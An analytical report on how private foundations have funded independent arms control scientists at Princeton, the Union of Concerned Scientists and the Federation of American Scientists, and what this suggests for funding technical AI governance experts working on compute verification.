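# Philanthropic funding of independent scientists in arms control, and its counterpart in AI governance

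## Independent arms control scientists and the foundations that paid them

Arms control covers the agreements and unilateral measures that limit weapons, their testing or their materials. Most people who work on it are diplomats, soldiers and officials, but since the 1970s private foundations, most of them American, have also paid physicists and engineers to work on nuclear arms control from outside government. These independent technical experts have scientific or engineering training, analyse security policy, and do not work for the government or company whose claims are at issue. Some work at universities, others in membership groups or small Washington offices.

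### Why a treaty needs physicists

A limit on weapons is worth little to a state that cannot tell whether the other side is keeping it. Verification means the measurements, inspections and records that one party uses to check that another is keeping an agreement, and how much of it is possible depends on physics as well as goodwill. A ban on underground nuclear tests needs instruments that can tell a small explosion from an earthquake at a great distance. A ceiling on warheads needs a way for inspectors to confirm that a container holds a warhead without seeing the design, which its owner will never show a foreigner. A government whose rival is building missile interceptors will want to know whether they work before it agrees to have fewer missiles.

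A single calculation can change what governments think possible. In 1940 many leading physicists believed that a uranium bomb would need tons of the rare isotope uranium-235. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, at the University of Birmingham, calculated that one kilogram would be enough. *Worriers and Optimists*, Hand's article for Princeton's alumni magazine, puts the true figure nearer 50 kilograms, still far less than the tons others had expected. Their memorandum helped to set off the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs.

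The two main fissile materials are highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, either of which can sustain the chain reaction of a nuclear weapon. Both are hard to obtain. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the fissile isotope uranium-235, and a state that wants to raise that proportion has to spin the uranium through thousands of linked centrifuges. Plutonium forms in reactors, and a reprocessing plant has to extract it from the used fuel. The argument for a proposed treaty to end production for weapons is that controlling the material controls every weapon that might be made from it. A United Nations consensus statement endorsed the treaty in 1993, but it had made no progress when Hand wrote, around 2010.

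An inspector enforcing such a treaty would have to distinguish weapons-grade uranium made last year from uranium made in 1960, which looks the same and which the treaty would allow. The Princeton scientists whom Hand interviewed could work out a sample's age by measuring certain products of uranium's decay. They had also shown that weapons-grade material gives off gamma rays in a recognisable pattern of peaks and valleys, so that a detector can identify it inside a container the owner refuses to open, and that traces in the air might reveal a hidden plant. These methods don't settle whether the treaty is a good idea, but they let scientists respond to the objection that countries would cheat by estimating how much a country could make before somebody noticed.

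### Why the government's own experts were not enough

Governments employ many people who can do these calculations, and some of the best early warnings came from inside government. In 1945 James Franck, a Nobel laureate on the Manhattan Project, took a report to Washington. It predicted that an arms race would follow the first use of the bomb and proposed a demonstration in a desert or on an island instead. The government did not take the advice, and wartime secrecy kept Franck from sharing it with anyone else.

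Secrecy is the clearest reason to want experts outside government. Officials knew how many warheads the United States owned but could not disclose the number. The Federation of American Scientists obtained it through freedom-of-information requests and published it, according to Benedict, Platz and Schlater in *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*, a conversation among present and former MacArthur Foundation staff.

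A laboratory that designs and tests warheads has a stake in whether a test ban is judged workable. Toma (2022) argues more broadly, in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, that governments pursue narrow national security aims and that someone has to check them. She compares about $47 million a year of private money for nuclear issues with $63.4 billion a year of spending by the United States government, a ratio of more than a thousand to one. Toma was writing to persuade donors to give more. The ratio shows how little of the expertise would exist outside government if governments alone decided what to pay for, but not whether additional private money would achieve anything.

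A closed circle of experts can also stop asking questions. Benedict, who ran MacArthur's peace and security programme from 1991 to 2005, recalls that few young people wanted to enter the field after the Vietnam War, and that by the early 1980s it felt stuck in a single way of thinking built around deterrence. Jerome Wiesner, a member of the foundation's board, wanted to pay graduate students and postdoctoral fellows because they would ask "rude questions". Outsiders could also talk to the other side when officials barely did. According to Ploughshares' *Our History*, the fund paid during the 1980s for programmes that brought American and Russian scientists together to work on treaty verification and accidental launch.

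The case has weak points because people outside government usually lack the classified data, and being independent of a government doesn't make them neutral. The founders of the Princeton group marched for disarmament in New York in 1982, and Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA's Program on Science and Global Security celebrates 50 years* (2025) gives the group's goal as a world free of nuclear weapons. Readers of the group's work should know this, just as readers of a weapons laboratory's work should know who funds the laboratory.

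Governments can also ignore independent scientists. Around 2010 the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an expert group administered by Princeton, published a draft treaty that would have stopped states from making weapons out of existing stocks of fissile material as well as new ones, but the US government preferred a weaker text. The group had more success on plutonium. Frank von Hippel, one of its founders, calculated that reprocessing would make economic sense only if raw uranium became far more expensive, and by Hand's account this convinced the Carter administration to give up reprocessing. If the account is right, that is a large result for a small group, but it comes from an alumni magazine and relies on interviews with the group itself. France, India, Japan and Russia continued reprocessing.

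### Three organisations

Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the Federation of American Scientists in 1945 to bring what they knew about the bomb into public debate. It is now a Washington policy organisation, best known in this field for its estimates of how many nuclear weapons each country holds.

The Union of Concerned Scientists began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1969, among academics and students unhappy with the military uses of science. It became a national membership group with its own technical staff, and it works on energy and climate as well as weapons.

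The Program on Science and Global Security is a research group at Princeton University. Von Hippel, a particle physicist, and Harold Feiveson, who had worked on the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the State Department, started it in 1974, the year of India's first nuclear test. It also trains young scientists and has published a peer-reviewed journal since 1989.

Some independent scientists had previously worked in government. Christopher Chyba, who directed the Princeton group from 2006 to 2016, had earlier served on the White House national security staff.

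### Four periods of funding

From the Second World War into the 1960s, much of the money for university research on security came secretly from the government. The Central Intelligence Agency and its wartime predecessor favoured Princeton and Yale. The air force had the RAND Corporation, and from 1960 a group of physicists called Jason spent their summers advising the government on technical problems. A scientist could still speak publicly, as Hans Bethe did for arms control while consulting for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, but Bethe was famous. Von Hippel told Princeton University that as a young man he had assumed he would need to be famous to do the same.

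Foundation money in the 1970s and 1980s made other careers possible. In 1973 the Ford Foundation set aside $4.5 million for university centres on arms control. Harvard got $3 million, and Cornell got $400,000 over five years. The foundation's president, McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, worried that the wartime generation of experts would retire with nobody to replace them.

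Much of the money in these two decades came late. Ploughshares opened in 1981. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012) dates that foundation's Avoiding Nuclear War programme to 1983, when tensions between the superpowers were high and they were talking little. MacArthur's programme followed in 1984 and gave away $133 million in its first seven years. Fear of the Reagan-era arms race brought these funders in, but that fear later faded.

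Both Carnegie and MacArthur claim some credit for what may be the field's best-known success, the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report* finds that a study funded by the two foundations did much to convince Senators Nunn and Lugar. Benedict instead recalls MacArthur's grantees discussing the idea with the senators at a gathering "around 1992", but Congress had already passed the law by then. Funders' recollections are the main evidence for a good deal of this history, and their dates need checking.

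The third period began as the Cold War ended. Ford turned to social justice and education at home. The Winston Foundation spent all its money and closed, and the W. Alton Jones Foundation dissolved in 2001, according to the University of Maryland's *W. Alton Jones Foundation*. The John Merck Fund stopped making disarmament grants that same year, having made 482 since 1987, worth $16.5 million in total. The fund explains in *Disarmament Grantmaking* that a foundation of its size could do more for the environment than it could to sway governments on nuclear policy. It is harder to say how steeply funding fell overall. Pasic's *Foundations in Security*, a survey for the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, cites a drop in grants for peace and security but points out that foundations were then redefining "security" to include migration, disease and the environment, so some of the money had been relabeled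 and some had left the field.

Funding then partly revived. The largest new pledge came in January 2001, months before the September terrorist attacks that people usually connect with the revival. That month Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, and former Senator Sam Nunn launched the Nuclear Threat Initiative with $250 million to spend over five years, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Launched* (2001) reported. In 2002 MacArthur announced new money for scientists in security policy, the start of what became its Science, Technology and Security Initiative, worth about $50 million. In 2008 the Pentagon opened its own programme for university social scientists. The revival was fragile, and MacArthur, by then one of the two largest private funders, closed its nuclear programme in 2023.

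### Who paid, and how much

Ford committed its $4.5 million in a single decision. The other main funders stayed longer, and their published figures measure different things. Carnegie has made more than 620 nuclear grants since 1983, worth about $180 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026). MacArthur averaged about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, on Toma's figures. Ploughshares had passed on more than $100 million by about 2015, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Give Peace a Grant*. The best available figure for W. Alton Jones is its $400 million endowment when it dissolved, reported in The Hook's *Lost foundation*. The foundation also gave heavily to environmental causes, so its endowment doesn't show how much it gave in nuclear grants.

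Adding these totals together could count the same money twice, because Ploughshares has no endowment and raises its money each year, some of it from Carnegie and MacArthur. The funders also shared grantees. The National Security Archive's *Foundation Support* lists nine foundations that supported the research for one book, a history of Israel's bomb that took eight years.

Most "nuclear security" money goes to things other than technical expertise, so the total is a poor guide to what that expertise costs. In January 2026 Carnegie Corporation of New York announced twenty grants worth $8.2 million, eight of them chosen with other funders. Judging by their stated purposes, three pay directly for technical work on verification or materials. Princeton gets $800,000 for independent research and training, MIT gets $400,000 to find out whether anyone could detect a nuclear warhead in orbit, and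 a London group gets $300,000 to estimate China's fissile stocks. Together these grants come to $1.5 million, under a fifth of the total. Including two more grants, for modelling the effects of nuclear weapons, would raise the share to about a quarter. The rest of the money pays for dialogues, wargames, fellowships, journalism and policy research, which may well be worth having but do not show whether a treaty can be checked.

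The form of a grant matters as well as its size. An organisation may spend core support on any of its work, but it must spend a project grant on a stated task. The MacArthur Foundation's published list of grants to Princeton includes examples close to both. In 2001 the foundation gave $600,000 over three years to support the Program on Science and Global Security. In 2005 it gave $50,000 for a workshop to develop the idea of a fissile materials panel, and $2.1 million to run the panel.

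### From fissile material to chips

Some funders now want experts of this kind for artificial intelligence. Their field is technical AI governance, the technical analysis and tools that help governments and others set, check and enforce rules on AI. Much of it concerns compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Compute verification means checking what AI chips exist, where they are and how their owners use them, so that a government can rely on a rule or agreement about the chips.

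Chips are only loosely comparable to fissile material. Both are physical, hard to make and easier to count than their uses, but chips are ordinary commercial goods and have no decay products from which an inspector could infer past use. The funder's position is more similar in the two fields. A funder worried about AI has to decide where to employ the experts, what kind of grant to give them, which technical problems to back, how to tell whether the work did any good, and when to stop. Foundations have made each of those decisions about nuclear weapons at least once, some of them badly. What did their grants achieve, how did they achieve it, and how much of that would carry over to a funder of AI expertise?

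## Where to employ the scientists: a university, a membership group or a Washington institute

A funder that wants to support arms control scientists outside government has to choose an employer for them before it can fund much else. The employer largely determines who reads a scientist's work, how quickly it has to appear and what the scientist can say in public. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Federation of American Scientists have each existed for half a century or more, so their records show fairly well what a university, a membership group and a Washington institute, respectively, are good for. In the 2000s the MacArthur Foundation also paid for a neutral go-between to introduce scientists to officials, with mixed results.

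### A research group inside a university

The Princeton program started in the university's engineering school and moved to the policy school in 2001. *Training Scientists for the Long, Global Struggle Against Nuclear Weapons* (Mian and Von Hippel, 2023) describes its training as an apprenticeship. Students, postdoctoral researchers and visitors, most of them physicists, work beside senior colleagues on current policy problems, and some of these collaborations have lasted a career. Former trainees have started similar programs in the United States and abroad. Since 1998, Princeton has invited physicists from both India and Pakistan to work together on the dangers of their countries' arsenals, which a weapons laboratory could hardly do.

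The program also edits the journal *Science & Global Security*. A paper on how to check a warhead is hard to publish elsewhere, since it may contain too little new physics for a physics journal and few policy journals could referee the calculation. The journal matters most to young scientists, who need peer-reviewed publications to get an academic job. A summer school also brings in young scientists. The program founded the school with the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology at the end of the Cold War, and physicists at the Union of Concerned Scientists ran it for several decades before Princeton took it over in 2020.

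The group's most ambitious product is the International Panel on Fissile Materials, which von Hippel and the Brazilian physicist José Goldemberg launched in January 2006. Campbell's *Woodrow Wilson School awarded $2.2 million* gives a slightly higher figure for MacArthur's founding grant than the foundation does. Carnegie later joined, and the two foundations together provided about $500,000 a year, according to Physics Today's *A disarmament agenda*. With this money, the Panel updated an inventory of the world's production and stocks of fissile material every year and wrote reports on particular problems. The Panel's *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* examines a production ban by type of site, with chapters on enrichment plants, reprocessing plants, fuel for naval reactors, surprise inspections at military sites and factories that have already shut.

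The Panel's membership probably matters as much as its calculations. Its experts come from sixteen countries, some with nuclear weapons and some without, so foreign diplomats had less reason to dismiss its draft treaty as part of an American dispute.

Princeton's scientists mostly reach governments indirectly, through former trainees, the United Nations and the press. In 2019 the group obtained a declassified French archive on nuclear tests in the Pacific. Sébastien Philippe, a researcher in the group, used it to reconstruct how much radiation the islanders had received, and worked with investigative journalists on a book about it. According to Princeton University, the French president then opened the state's archives on the tests and improved compensation for victims. The university also credits the group with starting the effort that led the UN General Assembly, in December 2024, to commission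 a study of the effects of nuclear war, the first in more than thirty years. A university group can work on such projects for years without knowing whether anyone will act on them.

### A staff of scientists with members behind it

Scientists at the Union of Concerned Scientists write analyses and testify to legislators, and the organisation then campaigns for the policies their analyses support. It can also ask a network of more than 22,000 outside scientists and other experts to speak up. Its annual report to donors, *Science Won't Be Silenced* (2025), gives a small example of its testimony, from Nevada. When the State Assembly considered a resolution supporting the moratorium on nuclear testing, the organisation testified that there was no compelling reason for explosive tests, and the resolution passed unanimously.

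The organisation ranks the expansion of the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act as its top victory that year. The act pays people whom the production and testing of nuclear weapons made ill, and Congress made another 125,000 people eligible after the organisation and its partners had worked on the issue for nearly five years. Compensation is not arms control, and an annual report is a poor guide to how much credit one member of a coalition deserves. Still, the case shows what this kind of employer can do. The job was largely to win support in both parties, and a university department has neither the staff for that nor much reason to try.

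By campaigning, the organisation loses standing with some of the people it needs to persuade. Its president and board chair open the 2025 report with a letter accusing "the president and his cronies" of pursuing power by authoritarian means. Officials in the administration they accuse are unlikely to ask the organisation for technical advice.

### Estimating China's arsenal from open sources

The Federation of American Scientists publishes its estimates in the Nuclear Notebook, a regular feature of the magazine *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. One estimate covers China, whose government does not say how many warheads it has. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025*, written by only four people (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), puts the total at about 600, with more in production.

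The work begins with collecting material. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026), the following year's edition, lists three kinds. The first comes from states and includes official statements, budgets, declassified documents, treaty data and missiles displayed in military parades. The second comes from news reports, other think tanks and the trade press. The third is commercial satellite imagery.

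The analysts then look for things that could carry a warhead, especially missile launchers, because these are big enough to see. Korda (2026) recalls in *Eyes in the Sky* that the Federation's team had followed China's forces for years through scraps of information in Chinese state media. In 2021, researchers using open sources found 320 new missile silos in China, including one field that Korda himself found. Until then, China had kept only a couple of hundred nuclear weapons.

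Estimating the number of warheads from the number of silos is harder, because a silo can stand empty or hold a missile with several warheads. One warhead in each of the new silos would add 320 to the total, and three in each would add 960. In May 2026, according to the American public radio station WLRN (2026), Korda had still not been able to confirm that China had put warheads in any of the new silos.

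The analysts must also distinguish warheads on missiles from warheads in storage. They believe China normally stores most of its warheads. But American intelligence reports describe some land-based missiles at higher readiness during exercises, and American officials have suggested in private that submarines on patrol may carry armed missiles. Kristensen's (2026) estimate, though made outside government, relies partly on what American officials chose to disclose. It allows for about 34 warheads on missiles as of January 2026, a figure to which he attaches "considerable uncertainty".

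Finally, the analysts compare their result with government claims. The Pentagon had projected that China would have 1,500 warheads by 2035. The Notebook team found that this number results from continuing the rate at which China added warheads between 2019 and 2023. They consider such growth feasible, though it depends on questions that nobody outside China can yet answer. This is useful to readers in Congress, who might mistake the projection for intelligence about Chinese plans when it appears to be an extrapolation.

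Others think the real number is higher. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that China would be unlikely to slow its production of warheads while building more missiles to carry them, and he cites a 2019 estimate that it had enough fissile material for 3,878 warheads. A country's stock of fissile material limits how many warheads it can make but doesn't show how many it has made. Still, the objection is a reason to have both the Panel's inventory of fissile material and the Federation's count of launchers, because each limits how far the other can be wrong.

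Agreement between published figures is weaker evidence than it looks. The tables of nuclear forces in the yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, summarise the Notebook estimates and are by the same authors, so a number that appears in both is a single estimate. If a funder stopped paying for the small team behind it, several apparently separate sources would end together.

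### A new agenda at the Federation

The Federation of American Scientists has changed its character more than once. In the Federation's *Revitalizing and Leading FAS*, the man who became its chief executive in 1970 recalls an organisation with 1,000 members and a budget of $7,000 a year that was close to shutting down. The latest change began in 2021, when its president left to join the Biden administration and Daniel Correa took over. Correa, who has degrees in law and economics, had joined the Federation two years earlier to set up the Day One Project, which develops proposals across science and technology policy.

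The Federation's own profile of Correa says he is widening its work to cover "all of science policymaking". Its statement of aims for the year to June 2024, in Charity Navigator's *Federation of American Scientists*, lists nuclear weapons alongside energy, climate, entrepreneurship and education. Correa (2025), in *2025 annual report*, highlights the year's work on wildfires, extreme heat and the effect of AI on biological and nuclear risks, and mentions the purchase of MetroLab Network, a non-profit working on city and state science policy. None of the four grants listed in the Packard Foundation's *Federation of American Scientists*, worth $580,000 in total in 2025 and 2026, is for nuclear work.

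The nuclear estimates have continued throughout, alongside newer nuclear work. In 2025 Carnegie paid for a summer bootcamp to teach new analysts open-source methods, and that September it funded a study of whether new technology could find mobile missile launchers. The Federation and the Princeton group have also argued that the United States and Russia could verify a successor to the New START treaty by remote sensing alone. A broad institute may protect a small nuclear team when nuclear funders leave, as MacArthur did in 2023. The danger for a funder is that the team becomes a minor department in an organisation whose leaders are focused on other subjects.

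### What the accounts show

| Organisation | Latest revenue | Share from foundations | Spending on nuclear and security work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton program | No separate figure | Unknown; more than $18 million from MacArthur, 2001–2023 | The whole program |
| Union of Concerned Scientists | $54.5 million (year to September 2025, unaudited) | 12 per cent | $5.8 million |
| Federation of American Scientists | $29.4 million (year to June 2024) | Roughly two-thirds (2020–2024) | No separate figure |

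Princeton does not appear to publish separate accounts for the program. MacArthur's $18 million averages around $800,000 a year, and Carnegie's 24-month grant from December 2025 is probably the $800,000 it announced the following month. Universities usually pay their professors from their own budgets, so a foundation that supports such a group does not have to pay for all the staff, but it cannot easily find out the work's total cost.

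The Union of Concerned Scientists takes no corporate or government grants, and foundations provide a minority of its income, 34 per cent in 2021 and 9 per cent in 2022. Foundation grants have recently been steady in dollar terms, at between $6.4 million and $6.7 million in each of the last three years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Financial Statements* for the year to September 2024 show that about 87 per cent of the foundation grants had donor restrictions, while 90 per cent of members' contributions had none. Members therefore mainly support general operations, and foundations mainly fund particular projects. That year the organisation spent $11.8 million more than its operating revenue, and investment returns covered most of the gap. No single foundation could force the organisation to close by withdrawing its support, and none could expect much say over what it does.

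The security programme there spent $5.7 million in the same year, $4.4 million of it on staff. Technical analysis of this sort needs few instruments, so grants for it mainly pay salaries.

The Federation's revenue swings widely from year to year, probably because large multi-year grants are recorded all at once. Filings in ProPublica's *Federation Of American Scientists* show $28.9 million in the year to June 2022, $11.5 million the next year and $29.4 million the year after. Spending is a better guide than revenue, and it rose from $1.2 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2024. The filings don't separate foundations from other donors. Grantable's *Federation of American Scientists*, which compiles grants from tax records, lists 56 grantmakers that gave $53.7 million between 2020 and 2024. Dividing that by total contributions of about $78 million gives the two-thirds in the table, though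 the years don't match exactly. The Walton Family Foundation was by far the largest donor, giving $18.4 million.

Growth on this scale brought some trouble. Auditors reported a material weakness in the Federation's financial controls for the year to June 2024, although the next federal audit had no findings. That audit, reproduced in ProcurementExpress' *Audit 395843* (2026), shows the Federation spending $7.2 million of federal money, nearly all on regional food business centers. This spending is unrelated to warheads and need not affect anyone's estimate of them, but it means that the Federation, unlike the Union of Concerned Scientists, now has government funding it could lose.

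### The neutral go-between

Each of these organisations wants governments to adopt particular policies. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large professional society, already briefed members of Congress on scientific questions but had done little on international security. MacArthur paid it to open a Center for Science, Technology and Security Policy in Washington as part of the foundation's wider initiative for scientists in the field. The center was supposed to bring university research to officials and tell universities what officials needed to know.

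Reviewers for the MacArthur Foundation looked at the center in 2007 and found that it did the first of these better than the second. They also found that well-known researchers at the leading universities respected the center's staff but bypassed them, because they had their own contacts in Washington. Researchers at newer university groups had few contacts and needed more help than the center gave them. Some grantees did not know what it offered.

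The reviewers suggested paying for travel and sabbaticals so that scientists from the newer groups could spend time in Washington, and opening the network to experts whom MacArthur did not fund. They acknowledged that any such scheme would have limits, because officials take advice from scientists they have come to trust. A go-between can arrange the first meeting but cannot maintain the relationship, or produce the right expert in the week a committee needs one.

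The center did best when it produced its own work. It assembled a task force on the reliable replacement warhead, a proposed new American design, and included several experts from the university groups. The press covered the task force's report widely, and members of Congress cited it in their decisions on the programme. AAAS's neutrality helped there, and the reviewers thought it was most useful early in a debate and among centrist politicians. On divisive questions it became a constraint, because the scientists wanted to take a side and AAAS could not help them do so.

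### Matching the employer to the work

Tenure is the best reason to choose a university, but a foundation will find it very hard to buy. A tenured physicist can spend ten years on an unfashionable treaty and offend any administration. But physics departments hire people to do physics, and MacArthur's reviewers doubted that junior scholars in this field would do well in them. They thought policy schools were more promising. Many of the graduate students MacArthur supported did not expect to find a permanent academic post. Even at Princeton, two of the program's five directors, Feiveson and Mian, have held research positions instead of professorships, and such positions usually end when the grants do.

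A scientist who moves to a membership group or an institute can accept less job security, because a technical doctorate keeps its value in Washington long after its holder stops doing research. But the move is hard to reverse. Someone who has spent five years testifying on missile programmes has no recent physics papers to show a hiring committee. The reviewers described advocacy groups as "way stations" for scientists trying out a career in policy, and most of these scientists then move further into policy. A funder who pays only for jobs in Washington will therefore eventually need a university to train the next people to fill them.

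Universities are the slowest of the three. A doctoral student may spend five years on a question that a congressional committee will settle within months. The reviewers wanted officials to tell scientists six months to a year in advance what information they would need, which is short notice for a thesis but ample time for a staff scientist with no classes to teach.

Access to officials depends only partly on the institution. Von Hippel could reach them from a university, but a new assistant professor could not. The most direct way to give a scientist access is a temporary job in government. MacArthur helped to start the Jefferson Science Fellowships, which bring university scientists into the State Department for a year and may keep them on as part-time consultants for five more. Sixteen served in the first three years. Fellows learn how decisions get made, but they cannot serve as independent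 critics of the government during the year they work for it.

These kinds of organisation are also less separate than they appear. Mian, who co-directs the Princeton program, sits on the board of the Union of Concerned Scientists, as does a former president of the MacArthur Foundation. This overlap makes it easier for a university group to supply analysis that others use in campaigns, as happened when Congress cut the budget of a nuclear fuel programme for 2007. It also means that reports from three organisations may represent fewer than three independent judgements.

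A funder that chooses the wrong kind of institution often still gets good research. MacArthur's reviewers judged that its university grantees "most often" had negligible impact on policy, which they blamed on a lack of skill and interest in reaching people outside the field. The groups that had cultivated reporters did much better. A campaigning organisation can get plenty of coverage but reach only officials who already agree with it. A funder will not detect either problem from a publication list or a file of press cuttings.

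In 2007 the reviewers asked policy-makers whom they listened to on biotechnology that might be turned into weapons. AAAS, Princeton, the Federation and two other university grantees had all taken part in that debate, but the policy-makers did not generally regard any of them as central to it. Decades of standing on nuclear questions had not given these groups the same standing in biology, where much of the knowledge was in private companies that none of them knew well.

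## What the grants pay for and on what conditions

Once a foundation has chosen an employer, it can pay for a faculty post, a fellowship, a stated project or the organisation's general running costs, or it can give an endowment and let the recipient live on the income. These options differ mainly in who pays once the grant is over. A fellowship ends with the grant, but a professor may stay for thirty years, so a foundation that pays for the first three relies on the university to pay for the rest. An endowment's income can in principle continue for ever, but it adds nothing if the university cuts its own spending by the same amount.

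### Buying posts for a successor generation

Ford intended its 1973 university centres to replace the wartime generation of experts, and they trained many people. Evangelista (2025), in *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States*, reports that more than 400 research fellows passed through Harvard's centre in about 25 years. Yet in 2002 Jonathan Fanton, the president of the MacArthur Foundation, was worried about the same retirements that had worried Bundy, and said, "We need a successor generation."

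The fellows had found few permanent academic jobs. In Physics Today's *MacArthur Pumps Funds Into Science Policy Positions* (2003), von Hippel said he knew of no new US faculty appointment in the field since the end of the Cold War. He explained that physics departments did not regard the analysis of weapons policy as physics, and that although many physicists advised the government, few taught the subject or did unclassified research on it. The shortage perpetuated itself, because a university without such a professor has nobody to supervise the next one. Judith Reppy, of Cornell's Peace Studies Program, said she had no doctoral students working on nuclear weapons.

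MacArthur asked independent experts and other funders what to do, and many of them recommended strengthening university centres. MacArthur then invited proposals for what became the Science, Technology and Security (STS) Initiative. Some of the bolder ideas came from the universities. William Long, who chaired the school of international affairs at Georgia Tech, said his school had suggested creating a tenured post.

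Nine universities received grants in the first round. The grants totaled more than $12 million, and most ran for three years. Their purposes varied widely, from continuing six nuclear security fellowships at Harvard ($946,000) to studying how vulnerable society was to terrorist attack at Carnegie Mellon ($1.16 million). The MacArthur Foundation reported grants of $2.1 million to MIT and $1.95 million to Princeton, but Physics Today reported $707,000 and $1.35 million. The difference for Princeton is exactly the $600,000 that the foundation had already given the program in 2001, so the foundation's figure probably includes that earlier grant.

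The MacArthur Foundation announced that the university grants would help create 10 tenured posts and 100 further positions for mid-career scientists and postdoctoral researchers. Stipends and fellowships were meant to produce candidates for the tenured posts. Scientists from government, industry or basic research would come for three months to a year, some as a step towards a permanent job. The universities would authorise the new posts, cover tuition and release time, and keep paying the professors even if the foundation did not renew its grants.

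The plan was looser than the announcement suggested. Physics Today counted five tenured posts, but the foundation's published purposes for the nine grants mention only four: two at Princeton and one each at Cornell and Georgia Tech. A three-month visit by a scientist could count as one position, as could a postdoctoral post lasting years. Spread evenly over 110 positions, $12 million is about $109,000 each, which would not support many people for three years without a large contribution from the universities.

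### The 2007 review

MacArthur commissioned an outside review in the initiative's fourth year. Fanton introduced the reviewers, George Lopez of Notre Dame and David Hart of George Mason University, at the annual grantee meeting. He wanted to know whether the foundation had created a working network or was "mainly supporting good work that was already underway". He also asked how the universities could sustain the capacity when MacArthur's money ran down.

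Lopez and Hart built on earlier reviews of individual grants. They collected staffing figures from the universities, searched databases for press coverage and interviewed policy-makers about two test issues, a nuclear fuel programme and the misuse of biotechnology. Experts at Hart's own university had worked on the fuel programme with MacArthur money, so the two reviewers were not complete outsiders. Their report for the MacArthur Foundation is generally favourable, but they estimated that the initiative would reach 60 to 70 per cent of its goal of 100 new professionals, heavily concentrated in nuclear and space work. They also thought the initiative's estimate of how many faculty posts it could create might have been too high.

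That estimate is a projection to the end of the grants, based on the grantees' numbers. The goal had also changed. The 2003 announcement promised positions, which one person might hold for a few months before returning to a laboratory, whereas a "new professional" is someone who joins the field. Fanton told the grantees that the initiative had supported more than 150 scientists at graduate and postdoctoral level, but the reviewers found about three dozen who had received direct support. He may have been counting everyone who had taken part in a funded centre's activities. Nobody had defined at the start what to count, so it is hard to say who was right.

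The reviewers' doubts about science departments extended even to scholars with tenure, and matched what von Hippel had told Physics Today four years earlier. A grant can pay a physicist's salary, but colleagues still vote on tenure and judge the candidate as a physicist. The universities seem to have understood this. Princeton put its new posts in the policy school, Georgia Tech used its school of international affairs, and Cornell shared its post between the Peace Studies Program and a department that studies science and technology as social institutions.

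Many of the trainees were leaving universities. Lopez and Hart concluded that in practice the initiative had supported "pathways out of science and into security studies outside of academia". They found former students and fellows, whom they thought very competent, working in campaigning groups and think tanks.

This was a failure by the initiative's first stated goal, a new generation of researchers based at universities. But MacArthur had been worried about a shortage of independent advice, and a physicist at a think tank can give a congressional aide a good answer about missile defence. By that measure the training worked, although the reviewers did not compare the trainees with similar scientists who had received no grant, some of whom may have made the same move.

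MacArthur had planned to fund the initiative for a few years and leave behind experts employed by universities. But trainees who joined policy institutes usually needed another grant, often from one of the same few foundations. The more successfully the initiative trained people for Washington, the more philanthropic funding they needed, and in 2007 the reviewers could find no comparable funder ready to share the cost.

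### What became of the posts

Cornell's post is the best documented success. Kathleen Vogel, a specialist in biological weapons, held it first, and Rebecca Slayton held it in 2025, more than twenty years after the first grant. The money also let Cornell hire George Lewis, a physicist who worked on missile defence. In The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grant for Peace Studies Renewed* (2006), the program's acting director calls these two positions the most important new things the grant had made possible. The roughly $3 million Cornell received over eight years also paid for students, visitors and research.

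At Princeton the grant helped to recruit Chyba, who arrived in July 2005, according to The Daily Princetonian (2006). By then most of the grant's original three years had passed. Georgia Tech's first grant was due to end in December 2005, but MacArthur let the university spend the money until March 2007, according to the final report of the Sam Nunn Security Program. It is unclear how long the posts at Georgia Tech, Carnegie Mellon and Illinois lasted.

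Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell, writes that many recipients used their grants to pay for existing positions, whereas his own university created a new one. The contrast is a little unfair, because Physics Today had reported before the programme began that only five of the nine universities would create tenured posts and that some of the others would support people they already had. MacArthur is therefore very unlikely to have been deceived. It had announced a target, but its grants did not require the universities to meet it.

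Further funding also delayed the test of the universities' promise to keep the posts. By January 2006 the MacArthur Foundation had awarded new five-year grants, worth nearly $8 million in all, to four of the five universities that had offered tenured posts. Georgia Tech's grant was to fund two such posts, and Cornell's would continue to support the one it had created. Universities that had agreed to do without MacArthur's money after three years therefore received it for about eight. Three years of funding had not been enough, but the longer support probably made the posts safer, because a new professor had time to earn tenure before the university had to pay the whole salary.

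### The Princeton grants, 2001 to 2022

The MacArthur Foundation's *Princeton University, School of Public and International Affairs* lists twelve grants to the Program on Science and Global Security, worth $15.1 million. Another five entries are for other parts of the university or name no program, including one for a journal issue on juvenile justice. The total sometimes given for the program, more than $18 million, must therefore include money not on this list or count something else.

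| What the money was for | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core support | 2018, 2022 | $3.8 million | 25 per cent |
| Broad research and training under the STS Initiative | 2002, 2005 | $3.5 million | 23 per cent |
| Fellowships and the journal | 2013 (two), 2017 | $4.0 million | 27 per cent |
| Stated projects | 2005 (two), 2011, 2012 | $3.2 million | 21 per cent |
| Support for the program as a trainer of researchers | 2001 | $0.6 million | 4 per cent |

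The 2001 grant is hard to classify, but counting it as core support would raise that share to 29 per cent. About two-thirds of the project money went to the fissile materials panel and its preparatory workshop. The rest paid for a study of the proliferation risks of small reactors and for work against the reprocessing of spent fuel and the use of highly enriched uranium in Russia.

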